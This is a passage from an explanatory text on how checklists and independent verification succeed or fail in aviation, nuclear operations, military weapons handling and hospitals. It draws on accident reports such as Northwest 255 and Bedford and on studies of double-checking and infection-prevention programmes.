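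## Checklists on the flight deck

Airlines are extremely safe and their crews run checklists on every flight, so people who promote checklists in medicine often cite aviation as the industry that made them work. But researchers who sat behind the pilots saw many of the habits found in operating rooms. Pilots recited answers without looking, ran lists from memory and sometimes forgot a list altogether. They did so far less often than surgical teams, and the aircraft had other defences when a check failed.

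Flight checklists date back to at least 1920. Degani and Wiener mention lists from that year that warned US military pilots not to trust any altitude instrument. But accounts of the checklist's origin usually start with the crash of the Boeing Model 299, a prototype bomber, in Ohio in October 1935. The crew took off without releasing the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still on the ground so that wind can't damage them. Army pilots then wrote short checklists for the aircraft, which became the B-17.

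US regulations require airlines to provide an approved checklist and crews to follow it. Pilots using the traditional paper card do not tick or sign anything, so box-ticking on the flight deck usually means giving a spoken answer without looking.

### How challenge and response breaks down

For their NASA report, Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews at one US airline on 72 flights, without telling the crews what the research was about. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines. They described how checks failed but did not count the failures.

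Both pilots are supposed to look at each control, but on some flights neither did. The pilot reading the list kept their eyes on the card, and the other answered as soon as they heard each item, especially when busy on the approach to landing. Several pilots seemed to know this was a poor check, because they looked over the controls after answering the whole list. That only helps if nothing interrupts them before they look.

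Other crews did not read the list at all. At night, some took out the card but left the light off. One flight engineer kept the card wedged in a crack beside the instrument panel and recited it from memory for a whole trip. On the Boeing 757, two of the six crews that Degani observed skipped the in-flight checklists on one leg. In both cases the captain was supposed to read them, and the first officer said nothing.

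Some pilots called several items in a row before the other pilot answered them all. This is quicker, but both pilots then have to remember the items and their order, which the checklist is supposed to make unnecessary.

One crew reported answering "checked and set" when the markers on their airspeed dials still showed landing speeds from the previous flight. They noticed only during the takeoff run. Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots read out the actual value wherever possible, to make such empty answers harder to give.

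A precise reply to a checklist item can still be false. Before Delta Flight 1141 took off from Dallas in 1988, a crew member called "flaps" and the first officer gave the correct reply, "fifteen fifteen green light", but the flaps were not extended. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the voice recording that the reply came less than a second after the call. *Facts of the Accident*, a summary by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists 14 deaths.

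Interruptions cause a different problem, because a paper card does not show how far the crew has got. In 1983, both engines of a Republic Airlines jet stopped at 35,000 feet over Utah. During takeoff a knob had come off the autopilot panel, and the distracted captain had called for the climb checklist earlier than usual. The first officer, who was new to the aircraft, paused partway through to wait until the captain wanted the flaps in. He then dealt with the flaps and a radio call, returned to the list, and apparently missed the switches for the centre tank's fuel pumps. The engines emptied the wing tanks while plenty of fuel remained in the centre tank. The crew turned on every pump as part of the emergency checklist, and the engines restarted at 12,200 feet.

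Several airlines told pilots to say "hold" and name the item when they had to stop partway through a checklist, but most of the pilots interviewed said they very rarely did. Some kept a thumb on the card to mark their place instead. One airline required crews to restart the list, which is reasonable only if the list is short.

### What an observer counted on 60 flights

Twenty years later, Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, put numbers on these lapses. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every departure from the written procedures, however small. He recorded 899, an average of 15 per flight, with a range from 1 to 38. They included 194 in the use of checklists:

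| What the crew did | Times observed |
|---|---|
| Skipped the initial setup from memory and used the checklist as a do-list | 48 |
| Answered without looking, before looking, or wrongly | 43 |
| Left out an item, or gave an incomplete or badly worded answer | 42 |
| Started the checklist at a bad time | 31 |
| Ran the checklist from memory | 17 |
| Forgot to call for the checklist | 13 |

Dismukes and Berman call these "deviations" rather than errors because some were sensible. A pilot who delays a routine callout to listen to air traffic control has probably made the right choice. The counts are limited because only one person observed each flight, so nobody could test whether a second observer would have agreed. The observer also judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads.

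Crews still completed the great majority of items properly. One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, so at the study's average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight, crews would deviate on fewer than 2% of them. Surgical teams in the Copenhagen operating room left more than half of the items unspoken. The comparison is rough, though both groups knew they were being watched. On this evidence, airline crews follow their checklists much more closely than surgical teams do.

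Crews were less good at catching each other's mistakes. Someone corrected only 18% of all deviations, which the researchers found disquieting. Earlier studies had reported 36% on real flights and 63% in a simulator, though their observers probably ignored many of the trivial lapses that Berman wrote down. Crews did better with mistakes that had visible effects. They caught 32 of the 62 errors in setting up the aircraft's systems, the kind most checklists are meant to find.

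Rank mattered, as it does in surgery. Monitoring captains corrected 27.9% of the flying first officer's deviations, while monitoring first officers corrected 12.1% of the captain's. The study can't show whether first officers missed the deviations they left uncorrected or noticed them and kept quiet. In simulator research that Dismukes and Berman cite, first officers tended to hint at problems while captains gave orders, and first officers were less likely to speak up if doing so would embarrass the captain.

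Familiarity among crew members may also help. Crews averaged 18.6 deviations per flight on their first day together and 13.9 after that. This gives some support to WHO's concern about surgical teams whose members keep changing, although the difference could have other causes.

On 31 flights studied in detail, 89% of deviations had no visible effect, and about 9% put the aircraft into a state that the crew had to correct, such as a wrong speed or a system set up wrongly. Because most deviations have no visible effect, pilots seldom learn from experience that their checks have become careless.

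### Northwest 255

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines Flight 255 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats (similar panels on the front edges of the wings) retracted. The aircraft struck a light pole 14 seconds after leaving the ground and crashed, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) gives the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist as the probable cause.

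Flaps were the first item on that list. The captain was supposed to call for the list once the aircraft was taxiing, and the first officer was supposed to prompt him if he didn't. Both should then have checked the flaps and called out the setting. The voice recording contains no call for the list and no mention of the flaps.

The crew was busy in those minutes. The airport had just changed the direction of its takeoffs, and the controller sent them to the shortest of the three runways. The first officer listened to a new recording of airport information and looked up whether the aircraft was light enough for that runway. The captain missed a turn, and they needed a new route. Other Northwest pilots testified that they usually finished the taxi checklist within a minute or two of starting to move. Degani and Wiener point out that by the time this crew had finished the other tasks, they were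 no longer at the place that would normally have reminded them to start the checklist.

A second check might have saved them. Until December 1986, eight months before the crash, the flaps were also on the short checklist that crews run just before takeoff. The airline had moved the item to the taxi list to give crews less to do near the runway, and it removed the duplicate with the FAA's approval. On the night of the crash, the first officer went through the short list, though not exactly as the manual required, and the last three of its four items were done properly. He might well have noticed the flaps if they had still been on it.

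Repetition is one of the main complaints about surgical checklists, but this case counts against cutting every duplicate. Degani and Wiener suggest a second check before takeoff for the one or two items, such as the flaps, where a mistake could kill everyone on board. Repeating many items may make crews careless about all of them.

The aircraft also had a takeoff warning that should have sounded when the crew applied power but did not because it had no electricity. The NTSB traced the fault to a circuit breaker but could not establish whether someone had opened it, it had tripped, or its contacts had failed. The checklist the crew ran before starting the engines included checking the circuit breakers. The first officer spent no more than two seconds on the panels behind the captain's seat, where this breaker was.

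Two other Northwest first officers watched Flight 255 from nearby aircraft and remembered seeing its flaps extended, but the flight recorder showed that the flaps had stayed retracted from the moment the aircraft left the gate. The fading light may have misled the witnesses, but they may also have remembered what they expected to see. Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed admitted to the same mistake, looking straight at a control in the wrong position and seeing it in the right one.

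### The Gulfstream at Bedford

On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire, killing all seven people on board. The crew had left the gust lock on, as the crew of the Model 299 had almost eighty years earlier.

According to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the pilots did not discuss any checklist during the flight. They also skipped the flight-control check, in which a pilot moves the controls as far as they will go in each direction before takeoff. It would have shown at once that the controls were locked, because the pilots had forgotten to release the lock. Data from a recorder on the aircraft showed that the same two pilots had skipped all or part of this check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs, with no ill effect.

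The two pilots had further signs of trouble. According to Code7700, a website for pilots that draws on the NTSB's account, they discussed a "rudder limit" message as they turned onto the runway. This message can appear when something blocks the rudder's movement. The engines then failed to reach their expected power because the lock was restricting the throttles. The pilot in command switched on the automatic throttle and continued. When the controls would not move at takeoff speed, he said that the lock was on. The crew could still have stopped on the pavement by abandoning the takeoff within about 11 seconds of that remark, but they took about ten seconds to brake and another four to reduce power.

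Gulfstream had designed the lock to make such a takeoff impossible. With the lock on, the throttles were supposed to move no more than 6 degrees, too little for the aircraft to gain much speed. When investigators tested nine other Gulfstream IVs, the throttles moved three to four times that far. Gulfstream had used a review of engineering drawings to show that the design met the regulations, and nobody had tested whether the lock worked. The review met the formal requirement but could not reveal the fault, just as a pilot's answer of "set" can't reveal a fault if the pilot hasn't looked.

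### How often business pilots skip the check

The NTSB had no figures on how common the omission was, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out. NBAA's resulting report, *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016), covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. Its figures come from flight-data recorders, so they measure what pilots did with the controls rather than what they said or wrote down.

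Crews made only part of the flight-control check before 15.6% of flights and no valid check before 2.0%. The 2.0% is a better guide to the danger of a repeat of the Bedford accident than the combined rate of nearly 18%. A Gulfstream's gust lock holds the elevator, ailerons and rudder together, so a pilot who fully tested any one of them would discover it. A partial check could still miss a fault in a single control.

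These aircraft came from operators that already collected and analysed flight data, which only about 1% of business operators did. If those operators are more careful than most, the rate across business aviation could be higher. The NBAA does not break the figures down by crew, so they could reflect a few pilots who nearly always skip the check or many who sometimes do, and each case would need a different remedy.

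The accident, which killed seven people, and the public investigation that followed had a limited effect on other pilots. Before the accident, crews made no valid check on 2.8% of flights. After the NTSB's first report in June 2014, that rate fell to an average of about 1.5%, but it had risen to 2.0% by the end of 2015. The rate of partial checks hardly changed, so the overall rate of missing or partial checks was almost the same in the last three months of 2015 (17.58%) as before the final report (17.66%).

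### What aviation has that operating rooms mostly lack

Aviation has become safer for many reasons, including better engines and training, so its overall record can't show how much any single feature contributes. The evidence for individual features varies widely.

Controls and gauges make a real check possible by showing the aircraft's true state, although someone still has to look at them. A pilot can confirm the flap setting from a lever, a dial and a light. A surgical team can look at a mark on the skin or an oximeter, but no instrument shows whether the surgeon has mentioned the risk of bleeding. On one of Berman's flights, the captain forgot to tune a navigation radio before an approach, and the crew found the mistake when they reached that item on the checklist. This example shows that such checks can work, but not how often they do.

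**Configuration warnings** sound when a crew starts a takeoff with the aircraft set up wrongly, whether or not anyone has run the checklist. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) lists three crashes after takeoffs without the correct flap setting: Detroit in 1987, Dallas in 1988 and Madrid in 2008. The warning did not sound in any of them. Pilots have also filed many reports of takeoffs they abandoned because the warning did sound. This suggests that crews forget the flaps more often than the crashes alone indicate, and that the alarm usually alerts them in time. Calculating its success rate would require a count of all takeoffs started with the wrong setting, which these reports don't provide.

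Alarms can also weaken the human check they are meant to support. At the NTSB's hearing on Flight 255, Wiener described pilots who were supposed to call out when they were 1,000 feet from their assigned altitude but waited for an automatic alert to prompt them. He called this a "primary backup inversion", because the person had become the backup to the machine. Two decades later, Dismukes and Berman estimated that crews missed this call, or made it only after the alert, about a third of the time. If someone has programmed the wrong altitude, the alert may not sound when it should, and a pilot waiting for it may not notice.

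Flight-data recorders clearly improve measurement. They exposed the Bedford crew's habit and allowed the NBAA to count a lapse that few pilots would have reported. Their effect on behaviour is less certain. All the aircraft in the NBAA's count were in monitoring programmes, yet their crews left out all or part of the check on nearly one flight in five. Collecting data is unlikely to change a habit unless someone looks for the habit and talks to the crew. The video systems in Copenhagen and Belgium are the surgical equivalent, but few hospitals have them.

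In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer joins ordinary flights to learn how crews work, and the airline does not discipline crews over the results. Most of the flights Berman observed were part of such an audit. For the others, management and the pilots' union signed a letter asking crews to cooperate, and every crew agreed. Dismukes and Berman say that these observations typically find more problems with checklists and monitoring than official check flights do, presumably because pilots are on their best behaviour when an examiner is grading them. Better information should help airlines improve, but this comparison does not measure whether audits reduce errors or accidents.

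Pilots who skip a check put their own lives at risk, while surgeons risk only the patient's. This may make pilots more careful and explain part of the difference between cockpits and operating rooms. But the pilots at Detroit and Bedford died in accidents that a check lasting seconds would probably have prevented. People who don't expect anything to be wrong may not feel that they are taking a risk.

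Several other remedies are supported mainly by expert judgement. Some electronic checklists sense the position of switches and highlight unfinished items, which should help crews who lose their place. Only one of Berman's 60 flights had an electronic checklist, so he could not compare error rates. He also admired a first officer who pointed at each switch while calling it out, but watching one pilot does not test the technique. Dismukes and Berman suggest programming simulators with unexpected faults that only a careful check would catch. This would give pilots feedback they rarely get on real flights, and airlines could use the results to measure whether the other remedies work.

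## Nuclear procedures and second-person checks

Two pilots who check a setting together often make the same mistake, because both expect it to be right and each relies on the other. Nuclear plants have the same problem when workers check valves and switches. Plant rules cover how workers use a written procedure and, for some checks, how far apart the two checkers must stay. Even so, plant workers have signed for inspections they never made, and an air base with several layers of checks lost track of six nuclear warheads.

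### Which procedures workers must have in hand

Each plant writes its own detailed rules. In a handbook for staff at its Callaway plant in Missouri, the utility Ameren sorts written instructions into three levels:

| Level | Where the instructions are | How the worker uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous use | With the worker, or with a colleague who reads them out | Read a step, perform it and mark it before starting the next |
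| Reference use | At the worksite, or with a colleague who reads them out | Read the whole section, perform several steps in order, then review and mark them |
| Information use | Anywhere | Work from memory and consult them when necessary |

Technical instructions belong to the first level unless the plant has decided otherwise. A continuous-use procedure is a do-list, and Callaway uses place-keeping to protect it against interruptions. The worker circles a step's number, reads the step, performs it and then draws a slash through the circle. After an interruption, a circle without a slash shows where the work stopped. The airline crew that lost its place in the climb checklist over Utah had no such mark. If someone else takes over, the first worker draws a line under the last completed step and writes "STOPPED" with a name, date and time.

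Workers must stop and call a supervisor when they can't perform a step as written, when an expected result does not appear, when a colleague expresses doubt, or when something feels wrong. That rule would have required the Gulfstream pilots at Bedford to stop when they saw the rudder message, and again when the engines failed to reach their expected power.

The handbook also lets workers skip a step without falsely recording it as done. They may mark a step "N/A" on their own authority if the procedure offers a choice, or if the step applies only under a condition that has not arisen. A supervisor must approve any other omission and make sure the reason is recorded. Nurses at Mbile had no comparable routine for reporting that a check was impossible, and they ticked that the surgeon had marked the site even though the hospital had no markers.

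In guidance for its inspectors from December 2022, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts that people don't always need to hold a procedure and tick off each step as they follow it. The choice should depend on the task, its importance for safety, the potential for error and the worker's experience. Some demanding tasks, such as work inside a sealed glovebox, need strict step-by-step use but leave no hand free for paper, so a colleague can read out each step. These documents describe good practice but do not measure how many errors it prevents.

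### Peer checks and independent verification

Callaway uses a second person in several ways. In a peer check, the worker identifies the component and announces the intended action, and a colleague agrees or objects before anything moves. The colleague then stays close enough to stop a wrong move. Concurrent verification is more formal and is used when a mistake would do immediate and irreversible harm. Two people separately confirm the component's state before, during and after the action, and both record it.

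In independent verification, another person, separated from the first "by physical distance, time and thought", goes to the component after the work and establishes its state. This person can't have been the peer checker or concurrent verifier for that action.

The US Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees the country's nuclear laboratories and weapons sites, explained the reason for the separation in a guide, DOE (1993). A verifier who watches an operator read the procedure, check the label, turn the valve and mark off the step will naturally assume that it was all done correctly, even though the operator may have misread the procedure or the label. A verifier who arrives later hasn't watched these steps and is less likely to make that assumption.

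The guide also describes how to verify a valve's position. The second person tries to turn the valve in the closed direction. A closed valve will not move, while an open one will turn slightly, and the verifier then returns it to its original position. Nobody should test a closed valve by opening it, because even a small opening could release something dangerous. A verifier who finds a valve in the wrong position leaves it alone and tells a supervisor. DOE prefers this physical test to control-room indicator lights because faulty sensors have made them show the wrong position, sometimes for a long time before anyone noticed.

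Full independence isn't always possible. Workers often set a partly open valve by closing it and counting the turns as they reopen it. A second person who repeated this would undo the original setting, so the two have to do the job together. A separate check can also miss errors. DOE tells the verifier to identify each component from the same drawings, procedures and labels the first person used, so a wrong label could mislead both of them. Running water through the system could expose the mistake because the test doesn't depend on the label, which is why DOE accepts some operating tests as independent verification.

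DOE reserves independent verification for equipment that matters to safety, the environment or the facility's mission, and allows exemptions where a wrong position would make no difference or would be obvious at once. Its current order, *Conduct of Operations* (2026), still requires DOE's nuclear facilities to decide which equipment needs independent verification and how to carry it out. The order defines independent verification as a check by "a separate qualified person". The definition does not require the check to be separated from the original action in distance or time, so how independent it is will depend on each facility's rules.

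### How often a checker misses an error

Engineers who calculate the risk of a nuclear accident need a number for how often a checker fails. The standard source is a handbook that two researchers at Sandia Laboratories wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates commercial plants. After a draft by Swain and Guttmann (1980), *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, the final edition of the handbook appeared in 1983 with these estimates:

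| Type of check | Chance of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with written materials | 10% |
| Routine check without written materials | 20% |
| One-off check with a reason for alertness | 5% |
| Check that requires active work, such as a special measurement | 1% |
| Routine check by a second checker, or by the reader in a two-person team | 50% |
| Check of equipment that could injure the checker | 0.1% |

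The estimates are lower for checks that people have a reason to take seriously or can't complete without doing something. A person who has to record a voltage must either go to the terminals and measure it or make up the figure. The estimate in the last row applies only to people who make the check, so it doesn't cover cases like Bedford, where two pilots skipped a check on which their own lives depended.

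These numbers are much less certain than they look in a table. Swain and Guttmann gave each one a range from a fifth of the estimate to five times as much, so a routine checker might miss from 2% to 50% of errors. They drew on plant experience, simulators, military and industrial records, and laboratory experiments, but used expert judgement where data were missing, including for many of the figures on checkers. In the draft, they recommended their probabilities for comparing alternative designs within a plant and for "gross comparisons among plants". The ranking of the checks is probably more reliable than the percentages.

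Later tests of the whole method offer some support. Kirwan (1997), in *The validation of three human reliability quantification techniques*, asked 30 assessors to estimate 30 error rates already known from real data. Ten used Swain and Guttmann's method and the others used two rival methods. Across all three, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate. That accuracy is enough to distinguish a rare error from a common one, but not a 5% miss rate from a 10% one. The exercise did not test the checker figures separately.

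In a more direct comparison, the airline crews that Berman observed missed about half of their errors in setting up the aircraft's systems. This is close to the handbook's 50% for the second member of a team, although the match could be a coincidence. The NRC has since compiled human-error data from many sources for a newer method of its own, and plans to add more as they appear.

### When the second checker trusts the first

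Suppose 1,000 valves are in the wrong position and two people check each one. Either of them, working alone, would miss 10%. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that both will miss 1%, or ten valves. But the correct formula is

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses *an error the first has missed*.

The second checker's miss rate stays at 10% only if the first person's answer does not influence the second, and if no shared cause, such as a bad label, misleads both. Suppose the second checker examines half of the valves properly and signs for the rest because a trusted colleague has already signed. If the first person missed 100 wrong valves, the second accepts 50 of them without looking and misses five of the other 50, so 55 wrong valves remain instead of ten.

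Swain and Guttmann called this problem dependence and divided it into five levels. For high dependence, they put the second person's failure rate halfway between the person's usual rate and certain failure, which gives (0.10 + 1) ÷ 2, or 55%, as in the example. Their formulas for all five levels give these results for the 1,000 valves:

| Dependence | Second checker misses, of the errors the first missed | Wrong valves that both miss |
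|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 10 |
| Low | 14.5% | 14 or 15 |
| Moderate | 23% | 23 |
| High | 55% | 55 |
| Complete | 100% | 100 |

A second signature adds nothing when the second check depends completely on the first. DOE's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) gives the example of a technician and a supervisor who each make an error once in 1,000 times. If they work independently, an error gets past both once in a million times. If the supervisor assumes the technician is competent and doesn't look closely, the rate is once in 1,000, the same as for the technician alone.

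The second check can make things worse if the first person relaxes because of it. If the first checker then misses 20% of the wrong valves and dependence is high, 110 remain (1,000 × 0.20 × 0.55), compared with 100 if one careful person had checked alone.

DOE describes several reasons for such trust. People stop checking a colleague with a great reputation, as in the handbook's example of operating teams led by a renowned surgeon. Junior staff hesitate to challenge their seniors. Others tag along and leave the work to whoever took the lead. Before the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, workers flushed pipes with water without inserting the metal disc meant to keep it out of a tank of a highly reactive chemical. An operator who noticed that the disc was missing later testified, "It was not my job to do anything about it."

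For these reasons, ONR warns its inspectors about safety cases that claim a very high level of protection by combining several supposedly independent human checks. Such claims are likely to be unrealistic because dependence between people is hard to identify and even harder to remove.

### Signatures for rounds that nobody made

All these calculations assume that the checker turns up. On 1 March 1992, the shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire compared an operator's log with computer records from the plant's card-operated doors. The operator had marked some areas "SAT", for satisfactory, but the door records showed that nobody had entered them on that round. NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-30* (1992) describes this case and others that followed. After Seabrook, the Millstone plant in Connecticut checked its own records and found that several operators had not completed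 rounds they had logged. Oyster Creek in New Jersey found false entries through random comparisons of the same kind. A check at Haddam Neck, also in Connecticut, had found no discrepancies by the time of the notice.

At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, two technicians did not follow the procedure for testing part of the system that shuts down the reactor in an emergency, and then made up figures for the calibration sheet. Door records would probably not have exposed them, because people can be in the right room and still invent a measurement.

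The notice prompted many companies to check their own records. The next year, NRC (1993) reported that at least 30 plant sites had one or more discrepancies between logs and door records. This shows that the problem was widespread but not how often it happened, because a site with one false entry counted the same as a site with hundreds. Door records can also mislead, because someone may enter a room without inspecting anything, or follow a colleague through an open door and leave no record.

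The inspections also found several of the same causes that lead to box-ticking in hospitals. Some operators did not clearly understand what their signature on a log sheet meant. When a shift included more than one round, operators tended to make the first carefully and the second much less carefully. At one plant, managers concluded that operators could not reasonably complete the required rounds in the time available, so the schedule encouraged false entries. Some of the inaccurate records came from fire watches, people who patrol an area to make up for a missing fire safeguard. If they skipped the patrol, the area had neither the original protection nor its replacement.

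The NRC did not fine the companies, because they had found the violations themselves or through audits that followed the notice, had fixed weaknesses in their programmes, and had disciplined the staff. Individual penalties ranged from unpaid leave to dismissal. This approach gave companies a reason to search their own records but did little to reassure workers who might have wanted to report that a round was impossible. DOE's handbook ranks the circumstances that lead people to break rules by their influence, with a low chance of detection first.

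False entries continued after the 1990s. In 2018, the utility Entergy agreed to an NRC order after investigators concluded that operators at its Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi had not toured all their assigned areas and had entered inaccurate information in the logs.

### The warheads from Minot

On 29 and 30 August 2007, staff at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota let six nuclear warheads leave without authorisation, a U.S. Air Force investigation confirmed. A B-52 bomber was supposed to carry unarmed cruise missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where crews would unload them, but six of the missiles under its wings still had nuclear warheads.

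Four groups should have checked what the missiles contained before takeoff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. If each group had independently missed 10% of errors, all four would have missed a mistake like this once in 10,000 times. But that calculation assumes that people do the checks, and a study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that staff had not followed the procedures.

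The bomber's crew had the last chance to catch the error. An officer was supposed to inspect the missiles on both pylons, the mounts under the wings, but inspected only the pylon holding the unarmed missiles. The officer could truthfully have reported that every missile they had looked at was correct, but the inspection could not have found the error because it was on the other pylon.

The bomber flew 1,400 miles to Barksdale and stood on the ramp for nine hours before a crew came to unload it. That crew had no reason to expect a problem, but it followed its procedure and discovered the warheads, ending a failure that several other groups had let through. Senator Carl Levin said in UPI's *Lack of focus on U.S. nukes 'extreme'* (2008) that nobody had known where the warheads were, or even missed them, for more than 36 hours.

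Outside inspections had not given enough warning. General Larry Welch, who led the Defense Science Board's study, told senators that nuclear inspections had become so limited in scope that "they don't really demonstrate operational readiness", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. The Air Force dismissed people and changed its training and weapons handling, according to the magazine's *Misplaced Nukes*. One incident can't show how often crews had skipped these checks before, when the missiles happened to be the right ones.

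### Double-checking children's medicines

Hospitals have used second-person checks for decades to catch wrong drugs and doses, especially for children, whose doses often depend on their weight. In an independent double-check, each nurse works out separately what the patient should receive. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and asking a colleague to confirm that it contains 4 ml.

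Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients at a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' notes with the medical records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

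| Check that nurses made | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

An audit that counted second checks would have reported 93.5% compliance, but hardly any of those checks were independent. Where policy required a double-check, the odds of an error with one were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% interval 0.65 to 1.21). The difference could easily be due to chance. Because only 231 doses lacked a full double-check, the study can't rule out a useful benefit or some harm. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

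Nurses could choose whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses, and they did so for 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower with a double-check (interval 5% to 46%). A nurse who asks for help because a dose looks odd has a reason to be alert, and Swain and Guttmann expected such checks to miss fewer errors. But the nurses who chose to double-check may also have been more careful. The checks weren't assigned at random, so the study can't separate these explanations.

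It also can't show how well independent checks work, because 36 doses are far too few to measure a difference in errors. The results are what we would expect if most second nurses trusted the first, but they don't prove that separating the nurses would solve the problem. To find out, a hospital could randomly assign some wards to independent checks and others to its usual practice, and have observers confirm that nurses in the first group worked out each dose separately.

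## Which features keep a check working

Hospitals have tried many remedies for box-ticking, but researchers have rarely tested one on its own, so most of the evidence comes from programmes that combined several. Two of these programmes, in Michigan and England, promoted nearly the same practices against the same infection, but the results were strong in Michigan and weak in England. The WHO pilot and Ontario showed a similar contrast.

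### Michigan's five practices

A central line is a tube that runs through a large vein and ends at or near the heart. Intensive care patients often need one, but bacteria can follow it into the blood. In 2004, units across Michigan began a programme called Keystone ICU to prevent these infections. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, describe the five things it asked of staff:

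- Wash their hands.
- Clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic.
- Use full sterile barriers while inserting the line.
- Avoid the vein in the groin if possible.
- Remove lines that patients no longer need.

Each unit kept the supplies together on one cart and used a checklist during insertion. If a doctor skipped a step, a colleague was supposed to stop the procedure unless it was an emergency.

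The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient has a line) to 2.3 in the first three months after the units introduced the practices, and to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The reduction was 66% after adjusting for hospital size and type. Nearly half of the 103 units had no figures from before the programme, but the fall was larger among the 53 that reported throughout.

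Hospital infection-control staff, rather than the people whose work was under scrutiny, counted the infections. But nobody observed the catheter insertions, and Pronovost and colleagues could not say how often doctors followed the five steps or which steps mattered most. They also had no figures from units that did not take part in the programme.

### England's falling trend

England's National Patient Safety Agency, which had also ordered hospitals to adopt the surgical checklist, tried to repeat this success between 2009 and 2011. More than 200 intensive care units joined its programme in four successive groups. Bion, Richardson and colleagues report in *'Matching Michigan'* that infections in adult units fell from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group to 1.48 across all four, almost exactly Michigan's final rate.

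Infections fell by 60%, but the staggered start showed that this reduction should not be credited to the programme. A simple before-and-after study would have led to the wrong conclusion. Units still waiting to join improved as fast as those already taking part, and each new group began at about the infection rate that the previous group had reached. The decline did not speed up after staff received training. Infections that patients had picked up before reaching intensive care, which the programme did not address, fell in parallel.

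Michigan's fall may also have been part of a wider trend, although Pronovost and colleagues say no similar fall occurred outside the state at the time. A later randomised trial in 45 American units provides better evidence. Infections fell from 4.48 to 1.33 per 1,000 catheter-days in hospitals that started the programme first, and from 2.71 to 2.16 in hospitals that were still waiting. The first group had more room to improve, but a general trend does not easily explain the gap. The programme probably works where staff are not already following the practices.

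### Why the same practices gave different results

For *Explaining Matching Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of which had joined the Matching Michigan programme. Staff mostly followed the programme's practices, which had been government policy since 2007. Hygiene during insertions was mainly very good, even in the two units outside the programme. Staff in one unit said the programme had transformed their work. In five units it reinforced earlier efforts, and in 11 it changed little.

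Staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that they should use the checklist while inserting the line, and only two units consistently did so. English patients became safer even though most units were not using the checklist as intended. Clean hands and chlorhexidine prevent infections whether or not anyone uses a checklist, so a checklist can help only when it makes staff do something they would otherwise have missed.

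The two programmes also treated staff differently. *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) reports that Michigan's teams met every six months, shared their problems and compared their infection rates with anonymous figures from other units. England's teams attended two training events and had little contact afterwards. Many saw the programme as another government order. A senior nurse in one unit said that managers' emails demanding infection figures had sent staff "back to just tick boxing".

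The Michigan account is less reliable than the English one. Its five authors put it together after the programme had succeeded, and two of them had helped to run the programme. In England, researchers watched events as they happened, although the English programme's clinical leader co-wrote their study.

### Coaching in Uttar Pradesh

WHO also has a checklist for childbirth. It covers 28 practices, such as washing hands, taking the mother's blood pressure and giving oxytocin, a drug that reduces bleeding after birth. Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, including Gawande, tested it with the kind of support that critics thought Ontario had lacked (*Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, 2017).

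They matched 120 government health facilities in Uttar Pradesh into pairs and randomly chose one facility in each pair for the programme, called BetterBirth. Coaches, who were themselves nurses, visited each of these facilities about 42 times over eight months, twice a week at first and less often later. At 30 of the 120 facilities, independent observers recorded how many of 18 practices the birth attendants performed:

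| | With coaching | Without coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Practices performed, two months after the start | 73% | 42% |
| Practices performed, four months after coaching ended | 62% | 44% |
| Death or serious harm within seven days of birth | 15.1% | 15.3% |

Coaching changed what attendants did, at least while an observer was present. Some of the improvement later faded, and checklist use fell faster. At two months, attendants in the coached facilities used the checklist for 57% of women on admission, but by twelve months they used it for 17%. They seem to have kept some of the habits after they had mostly stopped using the checklist.

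The trial measured harm among 157,145 mothers and their babies by combining stillbirths, deaths of newborns and mothers, and severe illness in mothers. The best estimate is almost no effect on this combined measure, with a 95% interval from a 17% reduction to an 18% increase. That interval includes the 15% reduction the researchers had designed the trial to detect, so they can't quite rule out a benefit of that size. Deaths alone did not differ significantly either.

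Several shortcomings may explain the coaching programme's results. Even with coaching, attendants practised proper hand hygiene at only 35% of births. Coaches provided no clinical training, medicines or equipment. Measuring blood pressure does not help a woman if nobody treats the problem it reveals, and attendants measured it more often but did not give more magnesium sulphate, which prevents seizures in women whose blood pressure is dangerously high.

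### Why more practices did not mean fewer deaths

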